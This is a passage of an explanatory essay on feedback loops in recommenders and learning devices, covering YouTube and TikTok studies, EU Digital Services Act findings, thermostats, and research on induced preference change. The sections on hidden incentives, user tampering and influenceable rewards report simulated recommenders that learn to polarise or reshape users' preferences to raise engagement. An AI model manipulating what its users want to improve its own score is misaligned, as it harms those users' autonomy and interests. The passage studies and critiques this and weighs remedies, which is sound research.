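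Even so, her strongest interests narrowed to a few items. She clicked less on things as she tired of them, and recommenders that follow interest moved on to things she did not tire of. Boredom therefore protects a viewer reliably only if she tires of everything on offer. With a large enough catalogue, a recommender may find the few topics that do not bore her.

People can also limit their viewing deliberately. Suppose a woman wants to watch 60 minutes a day and plans for that, but autoplay adds 20. Each week she reduces her plan by half of the previous week's excess. Her plan falls from 60 minutes to 50, then 45, and approaches 40, while her total falls from 80 to 70, then 65, and approaches 60. In the end autoplay has no effect on how long she watches, but she did not choose a third of what she watches. A recommender that measures interest by minutes watched might also treat her restraint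 as declining interest in the programmes.

If she then switches autoplay off, her viewing drops at once from 60 minutes to 40. By the same rule, she gradually plans to watch more, and within a couple of months she is back to about an hour. A two-week experiment would record most of the drop but not the later recovery. The participants in the Netflix study had used their accounts for at least six months, long enough to have adjusted in this way. Schaffner and colleagues say that only further studies could confirm a lasting effect.

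Some viewers cancel their subscriptions because watching takes up too many evenings. They stop producing data, while the recommender continues to learn from those who stayed. The records of those who stayed would make long sessions look more welcome than they were among everyone who had tried the service.

### What viewers choose and what the feed supplies

Real viewing records seldom show whether a narrow diet of videos came from the viewer or the recommender. Someone who watches forty videos about one politician may have gone looking for them. Research has often found that people's own choices matter a great deal. Jiang and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured the two influences separately and concluded that individual choice contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that on the film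 site MovieLens, both the films recommended and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. A feedback loop could explain that narrowing, but so could people gradually settling into their tastes.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They used automated accounts that first replayed a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account as about the person. Some accounts then continued with what the person actually watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with political videos that were less partisan than those the real viewers chose. The difference was largest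 for people who watched the most partisan content.

The researchers also played politically moderate videos on accounts with a partisan history. After about 30 of these videos, the recommendations beside each video no longer reflected the earlier history, whatever it had been. The home page changed more gradually. An early mistake about someone's politics should therefore fade if that person starts watching other things.

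This is strong evidence about YouTube's half of the loop, at least for political videos after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about the human half, because an automated account has no tastes for the videos to change. Earlier recommendations might have helped form the real viewers' tastes, and the method would attribute any such influence to the viewers.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the human half of the feedback loop: whether recommendations change viewers' opinions. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, who received either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy.

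These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a few slanted recommendations transform people's politics. They are less informative about slow drift. In the example with δ = 0.01, ten showings would raise the chance of a click only from 73% to 74%, a change that most experiments would miss. Long-term evidence would still be needed to show that slow drift happens. The results on political opinions may also not apply to other interests. For example, a person can watch more and more videos about dieting without changing her mind about any policy.

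### The European Commission's findings

European regulators have concentrated on this second kind of content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their designs create and take effective measures against them. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published several preliminary findings against TikTok and one against Meta for the design of Instagram and Facebook.

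The earliest of these dealt largely with defaults such as autoplay. On 6 February, the European Commission criticised TikTok's autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications and highly personalised recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Cyprus Mail's *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules* (2026).

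On 10 July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made much the same case against Meta. Julian Morgan explains in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Commission wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender that was "less engagement-oriented". The Netflix experiment gives some support to the demand to change the defaults, since it found that the default affects how long people watch. People who like autoplay could still turn it on.

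The finding of 6 November concerned the feedback loop itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more similar content the feed recommends. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the longer press release, which says the algorithm treats repeatedly watching or liking videos about weight loss or body image as "positive signs of interest". The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reported that, according to the Commission, the repetition could worsen anxiety, body dissatisfaction and existing eating disorders.

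Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, examined some 20,000 videos, and took advice from mental health professionals and system designers. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend, because they were concerned about repetition rather than any single video. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

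If the Commission is right, its evidence shows most of a feedback loop. What people watch changes the feed, and the feed determines which videos they can easily watch next. This leaves open whether their interests also change, which harm to someone's mood would not prove. Outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is, because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

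TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted its platform's architecture (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company also said it gave users direct and intuitive control over what they saw.

In its own risk report for 2025, TikTok accepts part of the Commission's concern. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok calls repetitive material "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that it may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the company does not say in the report how much repetition the models allow.

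The report rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so those figures cannot show whether dispersion works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them rather than by what happened to their feeds afterwards.

TikTok may have better evidence than its report contains. Martin cites a Bloomberg account of an internal review, which found that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We cannot tell from his death whether the changes would have helped him. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing their feeds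 with other users' feeds would show how much dispersion reduces repetition.

As of 6 November, the Commission had not issued a final decision on its findings about TikTok's feed. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Morgan notes that the final decision in the Commission's case against X came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, decisions on the February, July and November findings would arrive in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028.

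The Commission might also lose in court. Morgan thinks the harm is real but doubts the legal basis, because the act does not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or optimising for engagement. A company could argue that it could not have known that a general duty to reduce risks required it to switch autoplay off.

### Taking viewing time out of the objective

In its November finding, the Commission went beyond asking for warnings or breaks. It said TikTok needed to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. It objected that the feed gave viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something.

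An invented scoring rule shows how a "not interested" button could work as designed and still leave a viewer's feed looking the same. Suppose the feed adds one point to a topic whenever she finishes a video about it, and subtracts five when she presses the button. After she finishes twenty videos about weight loss, the topic has 20 points. Pressing the button once lowers the score to 15, which may still be the highest of any topic, and finishing five more of the videos brings it back to 20. TikTok's real rule is certainly more complicated, but any rule that combines frequent viewing data with rare button presses can have this problem.

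If the feed ignored viewing time, a single press would leave the topic at −5, and the topic would probably disappear. This would help someone who cannot stop watching videos that make her miserable, but it would also increase the effect of accidental presses and leave the feed with little data on people who never press anything. Viewing time is useful because every viewer produces it without effort, and people often watch things because they like them.

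Explicit preferences can mislead too. A man may ask for documentaries because he would like to be someone who watches them, and then enjoy an evening of comedies. Neither his request nor his viewing time is obviously the better guide to what he wants. Likes do not settle the question either, since the Commission found that liking videos about weight loss also brought more of them.

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, is more moderate than the Commission's demand to drop viewing time. As Martin describes it, the law would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A feed that used viewing time but also gave a little weight to stated preferences might comply, even if viewing time still outweighed the "not interested" button.

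## Whether a system gains by changing what its user wants

A feed that ranks videos by viewing time can raise its score by finding more of what a viewer already likes, or by changing what she likes so that she watches more. The second is induced preference change, in which a system changes what its user wants. Viewing time alone does not show whether this has happened.

A system may change what its user wants only as a side effect. It has an incentive to influence the user if changing the user would improve its score on its own objective. Even then, it may be unable to find or make a change that helps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system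 behaves that way.

### A thermostat, a step goal and a video feed

The Nest's Auto-Schedule may change what a family finds comfortable, but only as a side effect. It stores temperatures that people have set, and it has no score that would improve if the family became more tolerant. If the manufacturer gave the thermostat the objective of minimizing overrides, that would create an incentive to make people more tolerant, because people who put up with any temperature rarely touch the dial. But a thermostat that still only copied past settings could not learn how to do so.

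A step goal is meant to change people, but a rule that sets next week's goal 5% above the recent average has no incentive to change them, because it does not maximise anything. For the same step counts, it sets the same goal whether the walker has come to love walking or hates it. The CalFit app chose its goals to maximise predicted future walking, so it had both an incentive to change its users and a method for doing so. Those users had signed up for an app that would get them walking.

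The designers of a video feed may use reinforcement learning to maximise total viewing over several weeks. The software then tries many videos and receives credit for viewing that happens long after each one. If some early videos make people watch more later, the software can learn to show them, even if no viewer asked for this and nobody at the company thought of it.

### One showing or two

Suppose a viewer likes item A, which earns the service a reward of 5 every time it appears. She likes item B less, so its first showing earns only 2, but seeing it makes her like it more, and the next showing earns 10. A system with a myopic objective, which counts only the immediate result of each action, chooses A because 5 is more than 2. A system that adds up the rewards from two showings chooses B, because B earns 2 + 10 = 12 and A earns 5 + 5 = 10.

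Designers can also set how much the future counts by using a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the next step's reward. With γ = 0 the objective is myopic, and with γ = 1 both showings count equally. B is the better choice if

2 + 10γ > 5 + 5γ,

which means γ above 0.6.

A longer horizon strengthens the case for B. Over 100 showings, A totals 500 and B totals 992, and B would still have the higher total if its first showing scored −400. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for problems in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at first.

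The total of 12 comes from scoring each showing by the viewer's tastes at the time. By her original tastes, two showings of B are worth only 4.

### Myopic systems that change people anyway

Mozer set the discount factor in ACHE's lighting controller to zero, so each decision took into account only the electricity it used and the complaints it caused. Someone who got used to reading by a dim lamp would save the house money in later months, but those savings did not affect the choice of tonight's brightness. ACHE therefore gained nothing by accustoming her to dim light, though it could still do so by accident. If it dimmed the lamp to save electricity tonight and she adapted a little, she would be less likely to object when it next tested a dimmer setting.

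The same thing can happen with recommendations. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste and each item as directions in space. The closer the two directions are, the more she likes the item, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each time she sees an item she likes, her taste turns towards it, and the tangent of the angle between them shrinks by a factor of 1 + η, where η is her sensitivity. With η = 0.1, her liking for an item rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender that kept repeating any item she mildly liked would therefore eventually score almost perfectly, without planning or knowing much about her.

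Myopic objectives handle clickbait less well. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline earns more clicks today but leaves the reader disillusioned, so she clicks less later. A myopic recommender in this example always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon to remove one harmful influence can therefore introduce another.

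They say an incentive to influence exists if every best policy leads the person's preferences to develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This broad definition includes cases like clickbait, where the system gains nothing from the reader's disillusionment. A narrower test, which is more useful for predicting behaviour, is whether the system would choose differently if its actions had no effect on what people wanted. A myopic clickbait recommender would not, so the disillusionment is a side effect. The system that chose B in the two-step example would switch to A.

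Setting a system's discount factor to zero does not guarantee that it will ignore future rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next reward by one point, so a myopic learner should defect. The learner in the experiment used Q-learning, the method behind ACHE's lighting controller, with a zero discount factor and occasional random choices. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

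The learner could not see its previous choice and usually repeated it, so its estimates came mostly from rounds in which it made the same choice twice running. In those rounds cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns −½, so the learner came to favour cooperating, which pays off later, even though it did not look ahead. ACHE could not observe how far a reader had adapted to dim light, so it could have made a similar error, although nobody has shown that it did.

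### How training can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift need not be harmful. A collision alarm that works well makes collisions rarer, which changes the data it receives. They are concerned about systems that improve their scores by causing such a shift when the designers intended the improvement to come from better predictions.

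In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners with ordinary training almost never guessed this way.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. In large populations, learners now often made the sacrifice. A learner that happened to guess high had an easier problem afterwards, so it scored well when the procedure compared learners and copied the best. Although each learner's own objective was still myopic, selection revealed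 an incentive that had been present all along.

They then simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article used the service more. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and sped up changes in which kinds of reader used the service. It increased these changes only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them among less accurate learners. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can amplify them but not that they occur among real readers.

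One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner gives up immediate reward, another gets the later benefit. This worked well in the simple tests, except in some arrangements with few learners and frequent selection, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

A company that tests several versions of its software and keeps the best performer is doing a slow form of the same selection. Nest Labs, for example, judged two versions of Auto-Schedule partly by how often people adjusted the temperature. Comparing two versions once is far too little selection to find a subtle way of changing people. But a manufacturer that did this for years with hundreds of versions could end up with one that made households more tolerant of the temperatures it set, without any planning by the thermostat or intent by the engineers.

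### A simulated feed that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates its user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. In their analysis, recommendations affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect the opinions and would gain by doing so. The system exploits this possibility if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

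In the simulation, a Q-learning program recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance.

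The program learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles for the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy with kinds of user that were not in its training. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what they liked.

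A rough calculation shows why recommending unpopular articles increased total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 20 left-wing recommendations still to come, the system gains clicks overall if the right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. It would gain nothing by showing the right-wing article as the last recommendation.

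Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They consider this a reason for concern, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a designer who ruled out the polarising strategy would have lost little reward.

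The result depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research into social media, but greatly simplified it. If real effects are as small as those in the experiments by Naijia Liu and colleagues, a recommender gains less from polarising people and needs far more data to detect that gain.

People may also try to steer the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer's songs keep this listener on the service for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. The listener has to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time to make calm music the better choice for a service that maximises listening, and each refusal means giving up some enjoyment.

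Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead end up behaving in the way that suits the service. A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. The listener's tastes stay fixed throughout a session in this model, so it leaves out the possibility that the singer's songs gradually put her off calm music.

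### Estimating and penalising a change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, designers predict how it would change people. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to estimate how the users' preferences would develop under other recommenders.

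To judge a change in a user's preferences, the researchers compared it with two "safe" courses. In one, the preferences stayed as they were at the start. In the other, they developed as they would have under random recommendations, which served as an approximation to having no recommender. The researchers then estimated how much the user would have valued the same items under each of these two sets of preferences. A recommender with a penalty had to maximise the sum of these two values and current engagement, rather than engagement alone.

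| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users towards one small region of preferences, where their choices were more predictable. Judged by their original preferences, what they chose there had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

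The recommenders with a penalty have the highest sums partly because they were trained to maximize that sum. The engagement column shows the penalty's downside more clearly. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, to less than the plain myopic one achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

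In practice, designers would have to rely on estimates of people's preferences. The learned model overrated the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, giving it a sum of 8.9 instead of 6.3, but still ranked it below the one with a penalty. This is promising, but the researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain from changing people's preferences. The method also assumes that designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices.

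None of these simulations involved real users. Dean and colleagues reviewed models of recommender systems and found that researchers had concentrated on anticipating and controlling effects on society, and had done less to specify and monitor real interactions. The simulations are good evidence that systems trained with common methods will exploit changeable preferences where these exist, but they do not establish how changeable real preferences are.

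### When the reward function changes with the person

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues (2024) let the reward function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times.

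In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Bob rates the videos at −100 at first, but at +100 once they have made him a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing scores zero, showing the videos brings a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that looks at least three steps ahead and values each step by Bob's preferences at the time will therefore convert him.

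No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the mathematics cannot determine which set should count. The same numbers could apply to someone who hates the first weeks of running and then comes to love it, and many people would want a fitness app to get her through those weeks.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
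|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock them in, or leave the person miserable later |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up the chance to improve on that course |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit almost nothing |
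| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can still change people, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
| All possible sets, none worse off than if the system did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

In the two-step example, the viewer's preferences at each moment favour B by 12 to 10. Her preferences at the end favour B more strongly, by 20 to 10, because under them even the first showing is worth 10. Her preferences at the start favour A by 10 to 4.

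Following the preferences a user starts with can go badly wrong, though it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original preferences.

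### Whether created preferences should count

These examples all raise the question of whether a system deserves credit for satisfying preferences that it created. The argument that it does not has four steps:

1. A user's satisfaction counts in a system's favour because it is evidence that the system gave her what she wanted.
2. This works only if what she wanted did not come from the system. Otherwise the evidence would favour any system that could change her enough.
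3. Preferences that the system created came from the system.
4. Satisfying those preferences is therefore not evidence that the system served her well.

Premise 1 is open to doubt, because if being satisfied is good in itself, it does not matter where the preference came from. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health and supports her usual diet, and she ends up truly satisfied. Someone who cares only about how Alice feels has to call this a success, at least until her health suffers.

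Premise 2 is stronger. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of the videos that converted him, and if something later changed him back, he would approve of that too. A person's approval afterward can't distinguish good conversions from bad ones, because any thorough conversion would produce it.

The conclusion is only that Bob's new preferences cannot justify the change. They may still matter in deciding how to treat him now. A viewer who has come to love item B does love it, and refusing to show it to her because she once preferred A would not seem respectful.

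### Teaching, and the lack of a neutral baseline

Teaching changes preferences. A piano teacher who gets a pupil to enjoy practising helps create the preference the pupil later uses to judge the lessons. If a preference could never count in favour of whatever created it, the pupil's gratitude would be no evidence that the teaching was good.

A defender of the argument can point to other evidence: the pupil wanted to learn the piano in the first place, could see what the teacher was doing, and was free to stop. This is a good answer for piano lessons, but it implies that how a preference changed matters more than where it came from. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, and they would not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

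Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influencing what users want is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They cite psychological research in which people partly form their preferences while acting, using tools and answering questions. On this view, even asking someone what she wants can change the answer, so designers cannot discover a set of preferences free of influence.

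It is hard to measure how much a system has changed somebody, because the measurement needs a baseline of what the person would otherwise have preferred. Random recommendations could serve as the baseline, but in a 2022 simulation they also shifted simulated users' preferences, in roughly the opposite direction from the other recommenders. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues used a system that does nothing as their baseline, and acknowledged that this baseline is difficult to define in practice.

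Whether a thermostat has raised or lowered the temperature its user prefers depends on the baseline, because people get used to whatever temperature their house is kept at. Suppose a woman would choose 20 °C if no thermostat had ever influenced her, her old thermostat had accustomed her to 22 °C, and her new one has accustomed her to 21 °C. The new thermostat has raised her preference by a degree compared with no influence, but lowered it by a degree compared with the old thermostat.

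### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence instead of forbidding it. Their *bounded influence* rule compares the preferences expected under a system with those expected under a baseline. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at time *t*. The rule requires that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ a limit for each step. The baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some products, but for educational software it might be a human tutor.

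The rule usefully requires designers to state how much influence they consider acceptable. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment. With δ at 1 °C, a thermostat could shift somebody's preference by the full degree in a day. The total also keeps growing while a difference lasts. If the budget is 30 degree-days, a harmless permanent shift of half a degree uses it up in 60 days. Limiting how much the distance can grow from one step to the next would control the speed more directly.

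The rule also compares averages, so it could miss the influence of a feed that was equally likely to push a viewer to either political extreme, because the average could stay the same. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, budget and baseline open, and accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction.

More broadly, they criticize most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, for treating preferences as fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the problem with someone who develops an interest in politics on their own. A service that relied on an old model of this person's tastes would keep recommending little political content.

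*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates the problem in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and, at every step, moves that model a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. It also pulls the user towards the model with strength α. As circumstances change, people learn from experience which values now suit them, at a rate *w*.

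If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, and people do not influence each other, these rules imply that a person's values lag behind by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the lag is v/w. An assistant that pulls as strongly as it learns (α = λ) doubles the lag, and one that pulls four times as strongly as it learns multiplies it by five. An assistant that is persuasive and slightly out of date can hold a user back even if it has no incentive to do so. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change, because static ones risk locking in values that no longer suit the people who hold them.

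The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. In the two-step example, suppose the viewer still values A at 5 after she has come to love B. Two showings of A are then worth 10 to both her original and changed selves, while two showings of B are worth 4 to her original self and 20 to her changed self. B is the better choice if her original self gets less than 62.5% of the weight, but the viewing data cannot determine what that weight should be.

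## How to stop or limit a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a household device collects data and uses it to choose a setting, and the person living with that setting then produces the next data. Designers can intervene at any of these points, and someone outside the loop can check whether the setting is drifting. Several remedies are already on sale, but few trials have tested whether they limit drift, because most measured energy use or asked people what they thought of the product.

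### Choosing what the device learns from

One Californian's thermostat kept repeating the cool temperature he had set for his pregnant daughter's visit. He had no way to mark the visit as unusual. Yang and Newman, who interviewed him, propose *exception flagging*, in which the user marks a change as an exception and the device leaves it out when updating the schedule. They expected this to be simple to program but hard to design well. People may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, for example if a guest hasn't decided how long to stay. They may find it easier to judge afterwards, but then designers have to decide when the device should prompt them about old changes.

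Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave 30 British households one of three experimental thermostats for four weeks, with energy prices that changed every half hour. Two of the thermostats learned what temperature people wanted at each price. All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour, and the learning software ignored it. Households with one learning thermostat pressed the button 7 times on average and changed the temperature from the home page 13 times. Households with the other pressed it 14 times and changed the temperature from the home page 19 times. People will evidently use a button that the learning software ignores if it also does something they want.

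But the software should have learned from some of these boosts. One woman pressed the button because the price had fallen to 5 pence, and the software was supposed to learn how she responded to low prices. The button could only add heat, so it would not have helped the Californian family. Alan and colleagues found no significant differences in how people used the three designs, and did not test whether ignoring the boosts improved the learned settings.

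Even if nobody marks an exception, a device can let the exception's effect fade by giving old data less weight. Suppose a thermostat moves its setting a tenth of the way towards the temperature chosen that evening, so that each choice loses half its influence in about a week. The owner always chooses the same temperature, but on the tenth evening a guest sets the dial 5 °C too low. The setting falls by 0.5 °C, and thirty evenings later it is only 0.02 °C too low. A thermostat that gave every past choice equal weight would also fall by 0.5 °C, but would still be about 0.13 °C too low thirty evenings later.

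Forgetting old data works badly against steady drift. The thermostat owner with a = 1 and d = 0.5 °C gets fully used to any temperature and then turns the dial half a degree above it. The thermostat that forgets climbs by 0.05 °C every evening, or about 18 °C in a year if the dial went that far. The one that weights all her choices equally climbs more slowly as its data accumulate, and is about 3.2 °C too warm after a year. Its oldest data come from before it had much influence on her, and they keep the average lower. A device that discards old data may therefore lose its best evidence of what she wanted. A designer could keep the first few weeks of data permanently as a reference, but the device would then adapt less to real changes in the household.

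A device can also record whether the user chose each setting, approved it when asked, or left it alone. The European Commission made a similar distinction when it demanded that TikTok rely less on viewing time and more on explicit preferences. The British thermostats learned from temperatures that people had saved by pressing a button labelled "learn". However, some people make very few deliberate choices. If a device counts only those, a schedule based on three turns of the dial in the first week could stay wrong for years.

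### Limits on range and speed

Nest's Seasonal Savings feature limits both how fast and how far it changes a schedule. According to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*, it changes temperatures by a fraction of a degree a day, typically by about 2 °F in total. On the fourth-generation Nest, it also waits until a new temperature has taken effect before making another change. If it lowers the heating target and the next two days are too warm for the heating to run, it waits until the heating has run again. Otherwise it could count two days without complaints as approval of a temperature that nobody had felt.

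Limiting how fast a device can change its settings gives people time to object, but it does not stop the drift. If the thermostat's setting can rise by only 0.1 °C a day, the owner with a = 1 reaches an error of 2 °C after twenty days instead of four. Slow changes are also harder to notice. Google hopes owners will never notice the changes Seasonal Savings makes, which is good for comfort but means fewer people will correct a mistake.

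A cap on the total change stops the drift. The table compares a 2 °C cap with a reset that, after every seventh evening, returns the thermostat to 20 °C, the temperature the owner would choose unaided. It shows how far above 20 °C the setting is after she has turned the dial, assuming the cap also applies to the dial.

| Evening | No limit | Cap of 2 °C | Weekly reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
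| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average, evenings 8 to 14 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The cap limits how much error can accumulate, so the room stays at 22 °C. The reset clears the accumulated error once a week, but the room climbs to 23.5 °C before each reset. On average, the room is 2 °C too warm either way. Neither remedy removes the bias, because she still turns the dial half a degree too high each evening and the thermostat still records that as her preference.

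To remove the bias, the thermostat would have to stop learning from the overshoot. For example, it could prompt the user an hour later for the temperature she would like and store that instead. This would prevent further drift, but a setting that had already reached 22 °C would stay there, so the designer would still need a reset or an old record to correct it.

The reset column also relies on an optimistic assumption, that she gets used to 20 °C again as soon as the thermostat returns to it. If she is still used to 23.5 °C on the eighth evening, she will turn the dial to 24 °C, just as she would have without the reset. This is plausible, because the surveys from either side of the Huai River suggest that people get used to warmth faster than to cold.

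Both remedies also require a reference temperature, and the designer doesn't know that she would choose 20 °C. If the thermostat uses her first setting, and she chose 21.5 °C that evening because she was wet from the rain, a 2 °C cap allows 23.5 °C. A penalty for changing people's preferences, like the one in the simulated recommenders, needs a reference too. A tight cap can also be wrong when a household's needs change. Parents with a new baby may really want 23 °C, and if the cap prevents the thermostat from learning that, they will have to correct it every night.

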